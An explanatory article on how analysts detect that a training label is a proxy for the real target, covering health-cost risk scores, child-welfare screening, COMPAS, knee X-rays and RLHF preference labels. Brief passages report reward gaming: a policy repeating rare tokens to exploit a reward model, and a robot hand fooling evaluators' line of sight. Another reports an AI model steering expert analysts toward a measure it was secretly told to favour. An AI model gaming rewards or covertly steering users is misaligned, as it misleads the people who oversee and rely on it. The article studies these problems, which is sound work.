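# How analysts detect that a training label is a proxy rather than the target

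## What a proxy label is, and why accuracy does not reveal one

In supervised machine learning, a model learns from examples that each pair an input with a label, the recorded value the model learns to predict, such as a diagnosis, a price, or a yes or no. The target is the quantity that the people who build or use the model want it to predict or promote. Often nobody has recorded the target, so developers train on something else that has been recorded. A proxy label is a label that differs systematically from the target, not only by random error.

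In a well-known case from American health care, many health systems use software to pick patients with complex health problems for programs that give them extra attention. The target is a patient's future need for care. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organizations that use such software, points out that no dataset has a column for that. Many developers therefore trained their models to predict what each patient would cost. Sick people generate bills, but discrimination and barriers to access make Black patients who need care less likely to get it, and care they don't receive adds nothing to their costs. As a result, two patients with the same predicted cost can have very different needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used model of this kind and found that Black patients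 were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

The same substitution occurs with financial data, which record income but not creditworthiness, and with court data, which record arrests but not criminality. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) denotes the unobserved target by Y* and the observed proxy by Y.

A model can also predict the right quantity inaccurately. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from the light that skin absorbs, perform poorly on Black patients. An analyst who has true blood-oxygen readings can find that fault by comparing accuracy across groups. The same comparison does not reveal the cost model's fault, because the model predicted cost accurately for Black and White patients alike. In their work with dozens of organizations, Obermeyer and colleagues found that wrong targets were far more common than inaccurate predictions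 of the right target.

### Random error and systematic gaps

Every large set of labels contains mistakes, and their pattern often matters more than their number. Put the label and the target on one scale and write

$$Y = Y^* + b(X) + \varepsilon$$

where X is the input, b(X) is the systematic gap for inputs of that kind, and ε is random error that averages zero for every input. A model that minimizes squared error approaches the average label for each input, which is the average of Y* plus b(X). The random part has gone. The systematic part remains whole, and more data only helps the model to reproduce it more exactly.

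Yes-or-no labels behave in a similar way. If a clerk flips one label in ten at random, nine in ten cases whose true answer is yes are still labeled yes, and a good model learns to answer yes for them. If the errors are instead concentrated in one kind of patient, so that most of that group's labels are wrong, a good model learns the wrong answer for that group.

Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, deliberately added errors to the outlines of brain tumors in MRI scans and trained networks on the altered outlines. The networks were robust or fairly robust to unbiased errors but sensitive to biased ones.

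Random error can also cause bias, though. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) compares AI-made labels of remote job postings with a field that employers filled in. A regression on the AI's labels gave a coefficient of 0.086, where the true value was 0.150. Correcting the remote postings that the AI had missed brought the coefficient to 0.153, while correcting its false positives left the bias in place. A further test scattered the same number of misses at random among the remote postings. About one third of the bias remained, because the label was an explanatory variable in the regression rather than the outcome. The other two thirds came from which postings the AI had missed.

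### Preference labels and reward models

The same problem is harder with language models because nobody can write down a formula for a useful answer. Developers instead collect comparisons. An annotator, who may be a paid worker, a chatbot user or another language model, reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The recorded choice is called a preference label. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls such data a "proxy signal" and notes that the chosen answer need not be correct, since it only has to be better than the other and both may be wrong.

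Developers then fit a reward model, which learns from preference labels to give any answer a numerical score. Most use a formula from Bradley and Terry (1952), which has become the default for this purpose, according to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026):

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

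Given prompt x, the probability that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b depends only on how far the score of a, written r(x,a), exceeds the score of b. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score.

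Fitting finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. During training, the penalty for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two.

Finally, the developers train the language model, which they now call the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy toward answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

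If annotators sometimes click carelessly, their choices move toward 50–50 and the fitted scores move closer together but stay in the same order. If annotators instead pick the longer of two equally useful answers 73% of the time, the best-fitting reward model scores the longer answer one point higher. That difference correctly predicts how often annotators choose the longer answer, but it is wrong as a measure of usefulness because it rewards length.

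### Where a gap can enter

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method's problems into those with the human feedback, the reward model and the policy. Problems at any of these stages can create a gap between the target and the policy's behavior.

A label can differ from the target before any training starts, because annotators approve of what looks good to them, which may not be what serves the person. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. In another, annotators judged a robotic hand from two-dimensional images. The robot learned to place its hand in their line of sight to the object instead of reaching for it, because the two looked alike on the screen.

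The comparison format also loses information. Suppose annotators always recognize that a type A answer is worth 1, but recognize that a type B answer is worth 10 only 40% of the time, and otherwise overlook its value and rate it 0. Type A wins 60% of comparisons, although type B is worth far more on average.

A reward model can learn the wrong scoring rule from labels that are all correct, because many rules can fit the same annotator choices, even with unlimited data. If correct answers in the dataset also tend to sound confident, a reward model that scores confidence will fit the labels about as well as one that scores correctness.

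Training then pushes the policy toward answers that score highly but are unlike any that the annotators compared, and the reward model is least reliable on such answers. Lambert gives the example of policies that repeat rare tokens (word fragments) because the reward model has a quirk that makes it score them highly.

### Why held-out accuracy misses the gap

Developers normally test a model on held-out data, examples they set aside before training. This test shows whether the model has memorized its training examples, but not whether its label is a proxy, because the same process produced the labels in both sets. If bills understate the needs of some patients in the training data, they also understate the needs of similar patients in the held-out data.

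High accuracy on the labels can hide many errors about the target. Suppose a classifier gives yes-or-no answers on 100 held-out cases and matches 90 of the labels. If every label equals the target, the classifier is right about the target 90% of the time. If 25 of the labels differ from the target, the classifier is right wherever it matches a correct label or contradicts a wrong one. It is then right 85% of the time if all 10 of its disagreements fall on wrong labels, but only 65% of the time if they all fall on correct ones.

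| Labels that miss the target | Where the 10 disagreements fall | Right about the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | On correct labels | 90% |
| 25 | All on correct labels | 65% |
| 25 | At random | 70% on average |
| 25 | All on wrong labels | 85% |

If k of the classifier's 10 disagreements with the labels fall on wrong labels, it is right about the target in 65 + 2k of the 100 cases, which can be anywhere from 65 to 85. A classifier that has faithfully learned a systematic gap between the label and the target will score near the bottom of that range, because it reproduces the wrong labels. Even a classifier that matched all 100 labels would be right about the target in only 75 cases, fewer than the 85 possible for one that matched 90.

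The inputs, labels and predictions can be identical whether all the labels are right or 25 of them are wrong. Accuracy, error rates by group and calibration (whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies) are all calculated from those three things, so they come out the same in both cases. More examples from the same process would not help. Obermeyer and colleagues write in the Playbook that "no basic checks will tell you when algorithms are not predicting the ideal target." Guerdan and colleagues reach the same conclusion from measurement theory. The step from Y* (the target) to Y (the label) is an assumption, and analysts cannot test it against held-out data because Y* is unobserved.

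Held-out preference labels can show that a reward model predicts annotators' choices badly, or that a policy is exploiting one particular reward model, but they can't reveal a bias that also shaped the training labels. Lambert recounts an early experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. But both halves came from the same collection effort, so if the annotators shared a taste for length or confidence, both reward models would have learned it and the comparison would not have detected it. Casper and colleagues similarly criticize the common practice of judging a reward model by whether people approve of the policy it produces. The reward model also learned from human approval, so failures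 in training and evaluation tend to occur together.

Measured results can even improve while the true ones get worse. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn to outline parts of face images. They shrank the outlines on a growing share of the women's images and left the men's unchanged. As that share rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between men and women in the standard overlap score fell from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the altered outlines, but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against the original ones. They call this the "biased ruler effect".

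Parikh and colleagues also built an audit that uses no clean labels. It flags places where an image's label conflicts with a confident prediction from a model that was not trained on that image. With half of the women's outlines altered, the rate of suspected errors was 15.0% for women and about 3% for men. With all of them altered, the signal weakened because the model had learned the alteration. The audit therefore needs enough correct outlines for the model to learn the right pattern. It also assumes that when the two conflict, the label is wrong and not the model, which the labels themselves cannot confirm. *Learning to Segment from Noisy Annotations* (2023) argues that correcting bias without any reference is almost impossible, and its method requires a small set of carefully checked labels.

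### What has to come from outside

Detecting a proxy label requires information beyond the inputs and the labels. The most direct kind is a reference measurement, a second measurement of the target obtained separately from the label. For medical need, it could be a count of active chronic illnesses. For preference labels, it could be the judgment of experts who have time to check each answer, even if they can cover only a small sample. Records of later events can also help, such as what happened to a patient or whether a user's problem went away.

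Analysts can also use what they know about how the labels were produced, including the instructions annotators received and the earlier decisions that determined which outcomes could be observed. Or they can judge that some attribute, such as length, should not affect the score, and then test whether it does.

Repeated labels from several annotators also help, but mainly with reliability, which is whether a measurement gives the same answer when repeated. Validity is whether it measures the intended thing. Guerdan and colleagues liken reliability to statistical variance and validity to statistical bias. Ten annotators who all prefer confident answers will agree closely, even if the label is meant to measure something other than confidence.

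Even an accurate second measurement can mislead an analyst who has not decided what the target is. A health system that checked its predictions against a separate record of spending would find close agreement, but this would not show whether the predictions tracked need. Analysts have to define the target first, because they cannot derive it from the data alone.

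## Stating the target and listing the ways the label could miss it

A label audit is a planned comparison of labels with the stated target, and it begins with a written record. In their Playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues ask organizations to write down the decision each model informs, the ideal target for that decision, and the exact variable the model predicts. Where the target and the variable differ, the organization notes how the difference could harm particular groups and audits the riskiest models first.

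Getting these answers can take persistence. In the Playbook's example, a health system's population health team uses a "risk engine". An analyst asks which variable it predicts, and the team lead replies that it predicts risk. The analyst has to go to the developer's promotional materials to find that the variable is each patient's medical costs over the next year. The analyst then asks what decision the scores inform. They help the team choose patients for extra care, so the ideal target is health need that such care could address.

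Analysts start with the decision that the prediction will inform, because it shapes the target. Nearly every American emergency department ranks arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which combines a nurse's judgment of urgency with a prediction of how many resources the patient will use. One hospital worried that resource use also depended on race and insurance. The ranking determines who gets a quick, inexpensive first assessment, so assessing a patient who turns out to be fine does much less harm than leaving a critically ill one to wait. Obermeyer and colleagues asked emergency physicians and nurses which conditions they would not want to miss. A team then translated that list into diagnoses, laboratory studies and outcomes available in the hospital's records.

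Some gaps between the label and the target are easy to overlook even when both are written down. Clinics that predict missed appointments want to know who will choose not to come, but their records also count patients who had no way to get there.

### The oracle test

Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, propose a thought experiment they call the oracle test. The analyst imagines an oracle that predicts the label perfectly for every case, then asks which worries remain. Those worries cannot be about prediction errors.

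The test comes from work on a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The model predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years if the county investigates. That label stands in for severe maltreatment. Reporting and investigation rates may differ by race, so foster care may be a better measure of maltreatment for some groups than for others, and even a perfect prediction of foster care wouldn't fix that. The county may also have good reasons to investigate a family whose child would never enter foster care, in which case the stated target is too narrow. And a worker who knows that a child will enter foster care still doesn't know why, or whether help could prevent it.

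The original tool also had a second score, which predicted whether someone would report the child again if the county did not investigate. It never caught on, largely because county leaders did not support it. People report children for many reasons that do not call for protective services, so a more accurate prediction of repeat reports would still have given high scores to some children who did not need those services.

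The test also works for preference labels. A perfect predictor of an annotator's choices would favor a confident wrong answer whenever the annotator did. If an analyst objects to that result, their target is something other than the annotator's choice.

The oracle test needs no data, but it identifies only the possible problems that analysts think of. They can search more systematically with a causal account of how the labels were produced.

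### Five sources of bias

Guerdan and colleagues draw such an account as a diagram. It connects the inputs X, the decision D, the target Y*, the label Y, and Z, the information that the decision-maker had but the model lacks, such as what a caller said on the phone. The most important arrow runs from D to Y* and Y. The diagram includes it when the decision changes the outcome, as a medical treatment does, and omits it when the model predicts something like the number of objects in a photograph, which the decision can't affect.

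Outcome measurement error, such as the gap between health costs and health needs, can occur whether or not the decision changes the outcome. The other four sources of bias arise only when it does.

Intervention effects occur because past decisions altered the outcomes in the data. Suppose hotline workers investigate 80% of one kind of report, chosen at random. Without an investigation, 50% of these children would be the subject of another report within six months. With an investigation and the services that follow, only 20% are. Write Y(0) for the outcome without an investigation. Then for this kind of report

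$$E[Y \mid X] = 0.8 \times 20\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 26\%, \qquad E[Y(0) \mid X] = 50\%$$

A model trained on all the records learns to predict the 26%. If workers never investigate a second kind of report, and 30% of the children in those reports are reported again, the model will rank the second kind as riskier. But a worker deciding whether to investigate needs the 50%, the rate without an investigation. For an opportunity such as a loan or release on bail, the decision-maker instead needs the outcome if the person receives it.

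Selective labels exist only for cases in which an earlier decision allowed someone to see the outcome. Chouldechova and colleagues had 76,964 records of reports but trained and tested their models on the 46,503 that the county had investigated. For many of the rest, nobody knows whether an investigation would have led to foster care. Statistical methods can recover some missing outcomes of this kind, under further assumptions.

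Selection bias means that the cases with outcomes differ from those without. Re-arrest labels are missing for defendants whom judges held, and judges don't choose whom to hold at random. Groups that they have often denied bail are therefore scarce in the data, and models predict re-arrest less well for them. If judges released defendants at random, labels would still be missing for everyone they held, but the people they released would resemble the people they held.

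Confounding occurs when information missing from the records influenced both the decision and the outcome. In the hotline example, training only on the uninvestigated reports would recover the correct 50%, because workers chose at random which reports to investigate. If real workers instead investigate whenever the caller sounds frightened, the uninvestigated reports will be less serious than others that look identical on file, and a model trained on them will underestimate the danger. The remedy works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, which analysts cannot confirm from the records alone.

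Guerdan and colleagues exclude text generation from their framework, but they class human annotations as labels that the decision does not affect. An annotator's choice does not change how useful either answer is, so an audit of preference labels can focus on measurement error if the target is a property of the answers. If the target is whether the user's problem went away, the other sources of error matter too, because the user usually acts on one answer and nobody sees what would have happened with the other.

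### Accurate labels for the wrong circumstances

A label can accurately record the right kind of thing and still miss the target. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) discusses a 1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them. A neural network did this well, but a rule-learning program trained on the same data learned a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death. Physicians said the likely reason was that they often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the model would have given these patients low priority.

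The labels recorded who died under the care each patient actually received, and there is no reason to think anyone miscounted the deaths. But the physicians wanted to know who would die if everyone received the same care. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias. It usually arises because decision-makers want to know a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened to a case under a decision that nobody took.

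Tal distinguishes this from proxy bias, in which the label and the target are different kinds of thing, such as cost and illness. The death records are still proxy labels in the broader sense, but the distinction affects the remedy. An analyst can replace cost with a measure of illness, but no hospital has a record of deaths under equal care, and more data from the same hospital would reflect the same treatment of asthma patients. Tal suggests asking what the labels actually record, what their collectors intended them to record, and how that differs from the target as the people affected define it. Tal thinks machine-learning researchers seldom ask the last question.

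Language models often make the same mistake when they do the analysis. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models to write code for risk prediction in child welfare, health care and job training. In each case the target was the outcome that would occur without intervention. When the prompt did not explain how decisions affected outcomes, the five newest models wrote suitable code in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health-care responses. In another 57% of the child-welfare responses, they mentioned the problem but wrote code that ignored it. Adding a plain description of what the intervention does and how people will use the predictions raised the rate of suitable code to at least 99% in all three settings.

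Zhang and Coston therefore recommend a fuller written statement than the Playbook's. It names the past decision as well as the target and the label, lists the inputs available before that decision, specifies when the outcome was measured, and justifies the choice of training records. They have not tested these guidelines with working analysts. They give a reason not to leave the choice of outcome measure to an AI assistant, citing an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts selected the measure that researchers had randomly told their assistant to favor.

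### Reliability, validity and what counts against each

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) adapt social scientists' methods to computational systems. They treat validity as a matter of degree, which analysts establish through several kinds of evidence.

Reliability is easier to check. A model that rated teachers by changes in their students' test scores gave one experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, a swing far larger than any likely change in his teaching. For preference labels, an analyst can show annotators the same pair of answers twice, weeks apart, and count how often they switch, though some switches may reflect a real change of mind.

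Content validity is the extent to which a label covers everything that belongs to the target and nothing else. Analysts can look for failures without data by listing things that would change the target but not the label, or the reverse. If the target is reoffending and the label is re-arrest, a crime that never leads to an arrest changes only the target, and a false arrest changes only the label. AI annotators can also label the wrong concept. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites research in which language models were given a definition that departed from the usual one but labeled the familiar concept instead.

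Convergent validity is agreement with other measurements of the same target. For example, a fifth-grade teacher's low score was evidence against the rating model because her principal, her colleagues and her students' parents all thought highly of her. The other measurement also has to be sound. Two risk scores built on arrests will tend to agree, so their agreement isn't evidence that either measures crime.

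A label has discriminant validity if it does not track things unrelated to the target and does not track related things more closely than it should. If annotators pick longer answers even when the extra words add nothing, that is evidence against using their choices as a measure of usefulness. Merely finding that their choices correlate with length is weaker evidence, since longer answers may sometimes be more useful. The analyst needs some idea of how strong the correlation should be.

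A label has predictive validity if it predicts other things that should be related to the target and weren't used to produce the label. Held-out accuracy isn't evidence of this, because it only measures how well a model predicts the label itself. Cost scores fail this test because Black and White patients with the same score differ in health.

### Three labels worked through

The table applies these ideas to three labels.

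| Label | Target | Likely gap | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest within two years | Whether a defendant would commit another crime if released | Police miss many crimes, arrest some innocent people and watch some neighborhoods more closely | Arrests rise with the number of patrols while victims report no more crime |
| Health spending next year | Need for care that extra help could meet | Patients who cannot get care run up lower bills | Patients with equal spending differ in active chronic illnesses |
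| "Which answer is better?" | The answer more useful to the person who asked | Annotators reward length or confidence, miss errors, or have no real preference | Experts with time to check prefer the rejected answer, or annotators reverse their choices on a second viewing |

All five sources of bias can affect re-arrest labels. COMPAS, software that American courts use to score defendants, defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Arrests measure crime imperfectly, and detention prevents some crimes. Re-arrest labels exist only for people whom judges released, and judges don't release people at random. They may act on things they see in court that aren't in the data. A better measure of crime would solve only the first of these problems.

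Health spending can misrepresent a patient's need in two ways. Barriers to access can lower anyone's bills, which is a measurement problem, and the extra-care program may itself change a patient's costs, which is an intervention problem. The measurement problem probably deserves attention first, because only about 0.9% of records in the synthetic patient data that Zhang and Coston used belonged to patients in the program. They note that cost would still be an imperfect proxy for need after correcting for the program's effects.

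For preference labels, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind the usual method: each annotator has a preference between the answers, the task captures it, and combining the choices of annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. The first assumption fails when an annotator with no view on two answers about tax law must still choose one, and the dataset records that choice exactly as it would a firm conviction. Showing annotators the same pair more than once can expose such choices, but it would not expose a consistent preference for confident answers.

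### When people disagree about the target

One objection is that "helpful" has no settled meaning. If people disagree about what counts as helpful, there may be no fact for the label to get wrong.

Analysts can write down several candidate targets and test the label against each. For example, "helpful" might mean that an answer does what the user asked, that it is true, or that it leaves the user better off a month later. A label that fits none of these is faulty whichever target is right. If the label fits only the first, the training data favors that meaning. Guerdan and colleagues describe a related check, in which analysts train a model on one label and test how well it predicts other outcomes that experts consider reasonable stand-ins for the target.

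Obermeyer and colleagues took this approach to health, which is also hard to define. The racial gap in their cost example appeared in counts of active chronic illnesses and most of the laboratory values they examined, so cost was a flawed label under several definitions of need. The definition mattered more for the remedy, because retraining the model to predict active chronic illnesses raised the Black share of the high-priority group from 14% to 27%, while retraining it to predict avoidable costs raised the share only to 21%.

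The other reply is to agree on a single definition before trying to validate a measurement, as some research traditions require. Jacobs and Wallach consider it more practical to require only that analysts state which definition they are using. But Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, warn that people who measure unfairness in AI systems often neglect to define it precisely, so their metrics may mischaracterize it.

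Whether data can settle a dispute depends on what the dispute is about. Critics of COMPAS showed that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than White defendants. Its developer replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both findings can be true, and when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ, no realistic score can equalize both measures. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides disagreed about what fairness requires, a question of values, and should have debated it openly. Tal recommends consulting everyone with a stake in a medical prediction, since patients, physicians and insurers may define its target differently.

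A developer who trains a reward model cannot avoid choosing a definition of "helpful", because the model gives each answer a single score. Pooling the choices of annotators who interpret the word differently also produces a definition, but one that nobody has examined.

The developer could instead define helpfulness as whatever annotators choose. The label then cannot miss the target, but its accuracy is no longer evidence that the answers are true or help users. The oracle test shows whether the developer accepts this definition. If the developer would still worry about false answers even with a perfect prediction of annotators' choices, truth is part of the target and belongs in the written statement.

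## Comparing the label with a second measurement

Once analysts have stated the target, they can look for a reference measurement of the target and compare it with the label. The comparison is most informative among cases that a model scores equally. If two groups of patients have the same score but one group is much sicker, the score means different things for the two groups.

### Equal scores, unequal health

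*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* made this comparison at a large academic hospital. The data covered insured primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital used a commercial risk score to select patients for its extra-care program. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th. The software calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but did not use race.

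Outside researchers rarely learn which label a commercial model predicts. These researchers knew that it was total medical cost, and they had health records for the same patients, so they could check the score against both cost and illness. A score R treats the two groups alike on a measurement M if

$$E[M \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[M \mid R, \text{White}]$$

at every value of R. Cost came close to meeting this condition, but illness did not.

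| Measurement, at the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The researchers also compared laboratory results and vital signs, which depend less on how doctors record diagnoses. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher. Their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher, a gap that earlier research links to a 30% difference in mortality.

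Both results can hold because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less even when the specific illnesses were the same. Black patients had fewer inpatient surgeries and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis.

The extra-care program could have distorted the comparison by improving the health of the patients it enrolled, but the researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

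### From a gap in health to a change in who gets help

To estimate how many patients the gap affected, the researchers simulated swapping a White patient just above the 97th percentile with a Black patient just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic illnesses. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally healthy. The swaps raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

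The often-quoted 46.5% figure is better read as a measure of how badly the score ranked patients than as a forecast of what a better label would achieve. The swaps relied on illnesses recorded during the year the score was supposed to predict, so no one could have used a model that made them. They also never brought in a sicker White patient from below the cutoff.

The researchers trained three new models, identical except for the label, on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The first model predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic illnesses. The table shows the share of each outcome found among the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

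| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but all three did reasonably well on every outcome. The Black share of the group still nearly doubled from the first model to the third, so an analyst who looked only at overall performance might have wrongly considered the labels interchangeable.

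Doctors' judgment did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference between the two figures is well within chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The software's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients. Replacing the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The inputs and training method stayed the same.

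### The steps of the comparison

Analysts can follow the same steps with other labels:

1. Choose reference measurements. Several are better than one, and at least one should come from a different process than the label did.
2. Sort the cases into bands by the model's score, narrow enough that users would treat everyone in a band alike.
3. Within each band, compare the reference across groups for which the label may work differently.
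4. Retrain the model on alternative labels, with the same inputs, cases and training method.
5. Find the cases that rank high under one label and low under another, and read their files.

The core of this approach is to train a model on one proxy and test it on other plausible ones, which Guerdan and colleagues call outcome cross-validation. Strong performance on all of them is evidence that the first proxy is suitable. Researchers have used the method independently in education, criminal justice, child welfare and health care. The hospital results suggest caution, because the cost model performed fairly well on every alternative outcome and its fault appeared only when the researchers compared groups within score bands.

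Choosing the second measurement deserves the most thought, because a convenient one may share the label's faults. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives hospital readmission as an example of a proxy for quality of care, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* notes that readmission rates penalize hospitals that serve poor or non-White patients.

The fifth step can explain a gap that the earlier steps only detect. *Using Biased Proxy As Outcomes for Prediction Models* tested a label for disease recurrence that was inferred from patients' use of care. When the label recorded a recurrence, a gold-standard measurement confirmed it for 90% of non-Hispanic White patients, 82% of African American patients and 73% of Hispanic patients. The five-year recurrence rate among Hispanic patients was therefore 57% according to the label but 41% according to the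 gold standard. Among White patients, it was 37% on both measures. A detailed review of patient charts suggested that one cause was that the label had counted some delayed first treatments as recurrences.

Data scientists already do parts of this informally. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) examined how they construct the variables their models predict. Some participants compared several outcomes, and some looked for cases that a label definition misclassified. One participant, whose model predicted which medical records were clinically relevant, ran a field study to see whether its predictions saved clinicians time.

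*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) has the analyst test a finished model against several acceptable proxies and one unacceptable proxy that it should not be predicting, such as a person's race or an outcome other than the intended one. If the model predicts the unacceptable proxy just as well, its success on the others is little evidence that it predicts the intended outcome. With only a single acceptable proxy, the result depends heavily on which one the analyst picks, and it's unclear how well the model should perform.

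An audit may also leave an organization with no usable label. *proxymate* (2026) introduces a software package for checking and adjusting proxies. In two of the package's applications, analysts rejected every candidate proxy, and one rejection stopped the use of a personalization model trained on biased outcomes. *proxymate* separates four concerns: whether the cases represent the population, how well the proxy measures each case, whether it supports the right decision, and whether the results carry over to other settings. A proxy can correlate strongly with the outcome and still bias the estimate that a decision depends on.

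### Score bands for preference labels

Reward models also produce scores, so analysts can adapt the comparison to preference labels. Suppose an analyst suspects that annotators are rewarding length. The analyst collects pairs of answers in which the reward model scores one answer a point higher than the other. The higher-scoring answer is longer in some pairs and shorter in others. Experts with time to check the answers then judge which is more useful, without seeing the scores. If a one-point lead means the same thing in both kinds of pair, the experts should agree with the reward model equally often in each.

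The effort this test takes depends on the number of expert judgments, not the size of the dataset. With 200 pairs of each kind, and experts agreeing with the reward model about 70% of the time, the difference between the two agreement rates has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A test of this size can detect a large bias toward length but not a small one. Testing another attribute, such as confidence or formatting, requires enough pairs for that attribute as well.

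The experts' judgments can also be wrong in a systematic way, as the next case illustrates.

### Patients' reports and radiologists' grades

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Researchers developed the scale decades ago in White British populations. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The additional pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grade may not reflect some damage inside the knee.

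Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) found a way to separate these explanations. They used data on 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Each of the 36,369 observations included an X-ray, a radiologist's grade and the patient's pain score. They trained a neural network on 2,877 of the patients to predict the pain score from the X-ray, and tested it on the other 1,295. The network received no information about stress or other circumstances, so it could predict only pain that correlated with something visible in the X-ray.

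On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. Among patients with the same grade from radiologists, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of it. Among patients with the same prediction from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the prediction accounted for 43%.

A network might account for more of the racial gap in pain than the grade does by detecting a patient's race or weight from the X-ray. But its predictions still tracked pain after the researchers controlled for race, income and education, and they tracked it better than the grade did within every category of body mass index. The network accounted for less of the gap when the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data. It then explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for diverse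 training sets of the same size.

The choice of measurement could affect treatment. Under a simulated rule that required severe pain and a severe grade, 11% of Black patients' knees would be eligible for replacement surgery. Using the network's predictions instead of the grade raised the share to 22%.

However, pain reports are a noisy reference. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not determine which features of the knee it used. Their results are good evidence that the grade misses a visible source of pain, but weaker evidence that the network should replace the grade.

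The National Academies slides also suggest that such a label can go unchallenged because hospitals already store X-rays with radiologists' readings, while X-rays paired with patients' reports of pain are much harder to find.

### When extra inputs make predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when the label is a proxy, an added input can improve predictions of the label while making predictions of the target worse. The common practice of giving a model every available input, on the theory that useful information helps and the model will ignore the rest, can therefore fail.

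The main example is the use of arrests to predict crime. In a simple version with invented numbers, half of the people in each of two neighborhoods commit an offense every year, and the other half do so in one year out of five, at random. Police arrest 80% of each year's offenders in the first neighborhood and 40% in the second.

| Last year | Neighborhood | Offend this year | Arrested this year |
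|---|---|---|---|
| Not arrested | Heavily policed | 35% | 28% |
| Not arrested | Lightly policed | 52% | 21% |
| Arrested | Heavily policed | 87% | 69% |
| Arrested | Lightly policed | 87% | 35% |

A clean record is better evidence of good behavior where police catch most offenders. People without an arrest in a heavily policed neighborhood are therefore less likely to offend this year than people without an arrest elsewhere. But they are more likely to be arrested, because police there catch a larger share of offenders. A model trained on arrests will use the neighborhood to raise their risk scores, when it should lower them.

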